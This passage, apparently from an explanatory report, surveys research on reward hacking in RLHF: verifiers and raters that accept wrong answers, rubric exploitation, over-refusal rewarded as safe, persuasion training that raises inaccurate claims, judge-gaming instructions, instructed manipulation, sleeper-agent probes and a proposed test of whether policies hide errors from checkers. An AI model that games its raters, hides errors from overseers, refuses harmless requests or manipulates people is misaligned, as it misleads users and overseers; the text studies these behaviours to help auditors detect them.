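Human studies are expensive, but developers can't in general find exploits from their training logs instead. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) prove this in *Verifier Errors in RLVR* for reinforcement learning with an automatic checker, or verifier, that sometimes accepts wrong answers. They compare two worlds in which the same verifier accepts the same answers. All of those answers are correct in one world, but some are wrong in the other. Training uses only the verifier's decisions, so it leaves the same records in both worlds, and no analysis of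 those records can show which world they came from.

The argument also applies to raters if their approvals are the only information about correctness in the records. In the example run, the developer could save every comparison, score and gradient and still not know which approved answers were wrong. The auditor can use the 1,000 known answers to calculate the proportion of accepted answers that are wrong, which Moya and colleagues call the hacked share. It rises from 25 to 30 percent in this run.

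Several measures from 2026 use an independent check to determine where training's gains came from. In *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied models that answer questions about images and should refuse dangerous requests. One of their rewards depended mainly on whether the model refused, and for borderline requests it gave 2 points for refusing and 0.5 for answering. A much larger model, used as the independent judge, classified answers as hacking if, for example, they refused a harmless request or ignored the image.

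Their newly rewarded failure rate is the share of the trained model's answers that the judge classifies as hacking, counting only questions where the trained model's answer earned more reward than the starting model's. If this exceeds the rate among all the trained model's answers, the reward gains are concentrated on bad answers. That happened with both the smallest and the largest models, under both the refusal-based reward and a better one that also compared answers with a reference. For the smallest model, the overall hacking rate was 42.6 percent under the first reward and 25.5 percent under the second.

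Yao and colleagues conclude that training created new failures. Their measure doesn't quite establish this, because it leaves out whether the starting model's answer to the same question was good. The model could have replaced one bad answer with another that scored higher. An auditor can fix this by also counting how many of the starting model's answers passed the independent check. The judge was a model and the rewards were automatic, so the experiment doesn't show how people would have judged the answers.

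*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) tracked something similar during training. The rewards came from rubrics, which list criteria for a good answer to each medical or scientific question. A language model, the verifier, judged which criteria an answer met. Every 25 training steps, the researchers identified the criteria that the verifier had newly credited and used three stronger models to check whether the answer met them. The exploitation rate is the weighted share of these criteria that all three models rejected.

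| | Weak verifier | Strong verifier |
|---|---|---|
| Medical questions | Rose from 39% to 65% | 15–21%, with no upward trend |
| Science questions | Rose from 63% to 75% | 19–28%, with no upward trend |

Better verification helped a great deal, but it couldn't fix flaws in the rubrics. Even with the strong verifier, judges who used the rubric preferred the trained model's answers, while judges without it preferred the original model's. The trained model's answers covered more points but were less accurate and less concise.

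Mahmoud and colleagues also propose a warning sign that doesn't need the three judges. They show the policy the rubric, let it write answers, and then measure the probability it assigns to those answers without the rubric. In all four main runs, this probability peaked within 100 training steps of the peak in the three judges' scores. This is consistent with the proof by Moya and colleagues, which rules out a guarantee but not a useful correlation. However, the sign depends on the rubric describing good answers, so it could fail where raters or rubrics favor the wrong thing.

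An auditor could adapt these measures to human raters by examining newly approved answers, where raters approved the trained policy's answer but rejected the reference policy's answer to the same question. Suppose the example run has 250 of these and 120 are wrong. That 48 percent error rate is higher than the 38 percent for all the trained policy's answers, which looks like a sign of exploitation.

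Wrong answers among the newly approved ones may come from inconsistent raters rather than from training. Suppose raters approve any correct answer 80 percent of the time and any wrong one 40 percent of the time, which matches the reference policy's results. If two groups of raters judged the reference policy's answers, the second group would approve about 192 answers that the first had rejected. About 96 of those, or 50 percent, would be wrong, although no training had taken place. An automatic reward that always gives the same answer the same score doesn't have this problem. With human raters, the auditor needs either several judgments of each answer or a second round of judgments on the reference policy as a baseline. The false-positive rate on questions that both policies got wrong is a safer measure, because raters' random mistakes affect both policies alike.

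## Blind selection compared with deliberate manipulation

A rise in the false-positive rate shows that wrong answers have become more convincing, but not that anyone tried to make them so, because ordinary RLHF can have this effect without anyone intending it. If exploits that arise this way were weaker than those a skilled manipulator would design, an auditor could treat them as the milder problem.

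### Incentive, intent and habit

*Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes a system's incentives from its intent. A system has an incentive for a behavior if the behavior earns it more reward in training. It has intent if we can understand it as reasoning or planning about how the behavior affects some objective. When raters approve some wrong answers, RLHF gives the policy an incentive to mislead them. The policy may never act on that incentive, because it never samples a misleading answer that works, or it may act on it without any planning.

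Carroll and colleagues want the intent criterion to exclude accidents, such as a manipulative answer that a model tries once while exploring. A habit learned through RLHF is harder to classify because it is systematic, having been reinforced many times in training, but may involve no planning. They stress that designers remain responsible for a system's behavior either way.

*Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (2023) describes a causal test of intent based only on behavior. Roughly, an agent intends an outcome if it would have been willing to act differently had the outcome been guaranteed whatever it did. In the paper's example, a defender who is usually strong always defends, even when weak, because the attacker attacks whenever the defender retreats. If the attacker were certain not to attack, the defender would choose the honest policy and retreat when weak. The defender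 therefore intends to prevent the attack.

The test gives different results for a training run and for the model it produces. If raters approved every answer, a new run would give every answer the same reward, the covariance formula would give zero, and no misleading habit would spread. Approval is therefore why the habit exists. But if someone tells the finished model that the reader has already accepted its answer, it may still sound certain, because training has already made it write that way.

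Three cases need separate evidence.

| Case | What the developer asks for | Must the model represent the rater? |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary RLHF | Approval, as a stand-in for good answers | No |
| Training on persuasion or a judge's score | A changed opinion or a higher score | No |
| Instructed deception | An answer that misleads its reader | Yes, at least a rough idea of what misleads people |

Selection is blind when the model has no representation of the rater. In some cases, only the developer plans the manipulation, as when Dezfouli and colleagues trained an adversary on a model of human choices.

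### Training for persuasion

In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had language models discuss political issues with about 77,000 people in the UK. The researchers instructed every persuading model to persuade. After the conversation, people rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, and the researchers compared these ratings with those of a control group.

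To add selection, the researchers trained a reward model on 56,283 conversations to predict changes in belief. At each turn, the persuading model wrote at least twelve replies and the reward model picked one. By the best-of-n formula, picking from twelve adds at most 1.6 nats per reply, or 11 nats over seven turns, the average length of a conversation. That is close to the 10 nats of the example run, but those were for a single answer.

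On two open Llama models, this selection increased persuasion by 2.3 points and reduced the share of accurate claims by 2.2 percentage points, although nobody had asked for less accuracy. Fine-tuning the same models to imitate about 9,000 successful conversations instead raised accuracy by 4.9 points and hardly changed persuasion.

Selection had a smaller effect on models that their developers had already trained heavily, adding about 0.6 points. The researchers suggest that these models' replies were too similar for the reward model's selection to make much difference.

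The number of factual claims explains much of the pattern. Conditions that produced more checkable claims also changed more minds, and selection added about one claim per conversation on the Llama models. In the most persuasive conditions the researchers could identify, a conversation contained 22.1 claims, 29.7 percent of them inaccurate, compared with averages of 5.6 claims and 16.0 percent. That is between six and seven false claims per conversation instead of about one.

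*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with people who were trying hard to persuade. These people included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters were paid to prepare and could win bonuses of up to £1,000. The AI moved opinions 4.6 points further than the debaters did. Forty-three debaters then practiced against the AI and studied what it would have written in their place, but the AI still moved opinions 4.1 points further than they did.

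Much of this advantage came from volume. The AI wrote 294 words per reply and answered almost instantly, whereas the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, it made 12 claims per conversation instead of about 37, and its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. Psychological technique seems to have mattered less. The human persuaders relied mainly on stories, shared values or careful listening in 71 percent of their conversations, and these conversations were no more persuasive than the ones built on facts.

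The participants were also poor at noticing falsehoods. The share of inaccurate claims barely correlated (0.05) with participants' sense that the other side had lied or made things up. If raters are equally insensitive, their approval won't favor true claims over false ones. The AI's effect on opinions mostly faded, from 12.9 points to 1.9 after five to ten months. The fading wouldn't protect a training run, because a rater's label records the immediate effect.

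The AI in the 2026 study had no special training in persuasion, so its results show how persuasive an AI can be when it is given that goal. But its instructions told it to rely on information, the strategy that had worked best of the eight the 2025 study tested on thousands of people, so its plan was also a product of selection. Both studies measured opinions on political questions without a known right answer. An RLHF rater who can check a fact may be harder to persuade.

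### Training on a judge's score

*Reverse Engineering Human Preferences with Reinforcement Learning* (Alazraki, Tan and colleagues, 2025) compared tricks that people had designed with one found through training. The target was a judge, a language model that scores answers from 1 to 10. A small model wrote instructions, and a second model, which stayed unchanged throughout, followed them to answer a question. The judge's score for that answer was the small model's reward.

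Each designed trick exploited a known bias of judges. The researchers lengthened an answer, said that most people favored it, added an invented book citation, or presented it as a revision. They also tried a fixed phrase that earlier researchers had found by searching for words that raise a judge's score. The table gives the results for the smallest answering model.

| Method | Score from the judge used in training | Score from a new judge, GPT-3.5 | Answers that people flagged as attacks |
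|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.29 | 7.58 | 16% |
| Longer answer | 7.31 | 7.36 | 48% |
| Claimed popularity | 7.32 | 7.47 | 100% |
| Invented citation | 7.40 | 7.48 | 92% |
| Claimed revision | 7.61 | 7.71 | 88% |
| Phrase found by search | 7.41 | 7.33 | 92% |
| Trained instructions | 7.93 | 8.07 | 20% |

The trained instructions got the highest scores from both judges, although training had used only one of them. They didn't make the answers more accurate, as the model was right on 25 percent of math and reasoning questions with or without them. Alazraki and colleagues suspect that the judge favored a neater layout with labeled steps. The gain in score was smaller for larger answering models, at 0.35 and 0.16 points.

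Some of the trained instructions repeated the same phrases, and others were meaningless strings of characters that still raised scores. Nobody could work out a plan for fooling the judge by reading such a string. But selection doesn't necessarily produce subtle exploits. The fixed phrase also came from a search, and it was conspicuous and failed with the new judge.

The comparison gives training an advantage, because the trained instructions were improved using many of the judge's scores, while the designed tricks were fixed in advance. The flagging test is also limited evidence about raters, because it measured whether seven annotators who knew the possible attacks could spot them, not whether they would approve the answers. All the percentages are multiples of four, which suggests 25 answers per method. If so, 20 and 16 percent are five and four answers, too few to show that the trained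 attack is as hard to notice as no attack.

### Telling a model to mislead

In 2023, Sharma and colleagues studied sycophancy in ordinary assistants. Wen and colleagues point out that the human part of that study used a prompt that explicitly told the model to deceive people, so it could show that a model can mislead on request, but not that ordinary training makes it do so. They therefore separate intended from unintended "sophistry" and designed their own study to test the unintended kind.

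The 2025 persuasion study lets us compare an instruction to fabricate with selection on similar models. Hackenburg and colleagues told the larger Llama model to use made-up information. This raised the share of inaccurate claims by 2.5 points compared with the usual instruction to provide information, while persuasion fell by a statistically insignificant 0.7 points. Selection by predicted persuasion had reduced accuracy by a similar amount, 2.2 points, and had made the models more persuasive. The two accuracy figures have different baselines, and the instruction added too few false claims to be a strong test of deceit. Still, the result suggests that the falsehoods were a by-product of persuasion rather than its cause.

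*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar et al., 2026) tested Gemini 3 Pro with 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India. In one condition, the model had a hidden goal, such as winning support for a policy, and was told to use manipulative tactics. In another, it had the same kind of goal but was told not to deceive. A control group read a biased set of information cards.

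In the policy conversations, manipulative tactics appeared in 30.3 percent of replies when the model was instructed to use them and in 8.8 percent when it wasn't. The two conditions didn't differ significantly in how they affected people's views of policy or their willingness to act on them, though this doesn't prove that they were equally effective. Explicit manipulation did work better on some measures outside the policy conversations. It strengthened more people's existing investment preferences and reversed more people's choices between two health supplements.

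Some tactics may even have backfired. People's beliefs changed less in conversations where the model appealed to fear or guilt, and more in those where it disparaged a group of people or cast doubt on the person's surroundings. These are correlations, and the model may have used fear and guilt when people were already resisting. But the 2025 persuasion study gives experimental evidence that following a theory of persuasion can make a persuader less effective. Instructions based on moral reframing, which ties a position to the listener's own values, did worse than telling the model to be as persuasive as it could.

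A deliberate manipulator can fail because its theory of the audience is wrong. Blind selection doesn't need a theory because it keeps whatever raters approved, but it requires many of their judgments and can only keep behavior the model has already tried. A manipulator can start without any judgments and devise something new for an unfamiliar audience.

### What a probe can detect

If deliberate deception leaves a trace inside a model, an auditor might hope to find the same trace after RLHF. A probe looks for such traces in the model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing text. Researchers had earlier built a "sleeper agent", a model that writes flawed programs when a particular trigger appears in its prompt. A probe detected this behavior with an AUROC of 99.3 percent, which is how often it ranked a random bad case above a random good one. Guessing would give 50 percent.

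That probe simply used the difference between the model's activations when it answered yes and when it answered no to a question about whether it was a helpful AI. Wen and colleagues replaced this with a small trained network and tried many settings. Their version worked well on the sleeper agent, but did little better than guessing on their own RLHF-trained model.

The dispute over their training runs affects the explanation of this result more than the result itself. Wen and colleagues describe the probe as classifying correct and incorrect programs, so the stories missing from their question-answering runs may not matter here. But some problem descriptions in the programming runs were also cut short, and a model with 7 billion parameters may have lacked any internal signal that its programs were wrong, which would have left the probe nothing to detect. The sleeper agent's prompts, in contrast,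 contained a trigger that switched it into a different mode, and the probe may have detected the switch.

A fairer test would use only wrong answers to questions the trained model can answer correctly in another setting, for example when the prompt asks for only the answer. If the probe still failed, that would be better evidence that unintended misleading leaves no such trace. Meanwhile, an auditor shouldn't clear an RLHF run just because a probe that detects planted backdoors finds nothing in it.

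### When selection stops being blind

Selection can itself produce a model that takes its rater into account. A reasoning model writes out intermediate steps before it answers, and some of those steps might concern what the rater can check. Suppose this happens in one answer in 1,000, and that such answers earn two units more reward because their errors are harder to find. At η = 3, 29 percent of answers would include such reasoning at the optimum. The covariance formula applies to thinking about the rater as it does to any other trait.

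Behavior that fits the raters closely is weak evidence that the model reasoned about them. Wen and colleagues trained a programming model whose wrong programs could pass evaluators' own tests. They suggest that the model may have learned to predict those tests, but its training on other simple tests could explain the result just as well.

Personal details about a rater may do little to help a model manipulate them. In the 2025 persuasion study, giving models details such as a person's initial opinion and reasons for it made the models only 0.4 points more persuasive on average. Information about a rater's checking habits could be much more useful, because a policy that can predict which tests a rater will run can confine its errors to places those tests don't cover.

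Reading a model's written reasoning would catch some cases of deliberate manipulation. But the model may leave the rater out of its written steps, and Carroll and colleagues warn that a system's planning may not be recognizable as planning to influence a person. An auditor can avoid this problem by testing behavior. The auditor gives the policy the same programming tasks but varies whether the reader is described as running the program on large inputs or only reading the code. A blind policy's errors should stay in roughly the same places, so if the errors move to wherever the reader won't look, the policy is using a representation of the reader.

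Even then, the policy might only be working harder on the parts that someone will check, as people do. To distinguish this from an intent to mislead, the auditor can add a condition where the reader will accept any answer, as in the causal test. A policy that was saving effort should then become careless, while one that was trying to mislead should have no reason to disguise errors. The descriptions should include kinds of reader that training never covered, because a policy can learn a fixed response to a familiar clue. The simulated therapy chatbot that Williams and colleagues trained learned such a response to users' favorite colors.

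Akbulut and colleagues and both teams of persuasion researchers studied capable models, including Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, but none of them tested whether RLHF has taught such models to represent their raters.

### A test with equal query budgets

None of these studies gives blind selection and deliberate manipulation the same model, the same questions and the same number of human judgments. A direct test could use questions about a passage, each with one right and one wrong option. The models, any reward models and the raters would all receive the whole passage. Three versions of one starting model would each get 20,000 judgments:

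- **Ordinary RLHF.** The model chooses an option and argues for it, and training rewards approval.
- **Persuasion training.** The researchers assign an option at random, right or wrong, and training rewards the model for convincing raters of it.
- **Instructed deception.** The model's weights stay fixed. It receives the same assignments, reads which of its arguments worked after each batch, and rewrites its own strategy.

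The second version is needed to separate the effect of the goal from the effect of the method. It learns by selection, as ordinary RLHF does, so any difference between those two comes from the goal. Instructed deception also tries to persuade, so where its results differ from the second version's, the method is the cause.

New raters would then judge arguments for the wrong option on questions that both the starting model and the RLHF model got wrong. All versions would defend the same option within the same word limit, because longer replies have room for more claims. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference of 10 percentage points in approval, the study would need about 400 independent judgments per version. A difference of 5 points would need about 1,600. A separate group could try to spot manipulation, because the deliberately manipulative arguments might be more persuasive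 but easier to recognize.

The researchers should repeat the test after 0, 1,000, 5,000 and 20,000 judgments. The instructed model will probably lead at first, since it can use what it has already learned about people. If ordinary RLHF overtakes it after 5,000 judgments, a run with 100,000 comparisons could well produce stronger exploits than deliberate manipulation does. If RLHF never catches up, auditors could use the instructed model as a benchmark for how far their raters can be misled.
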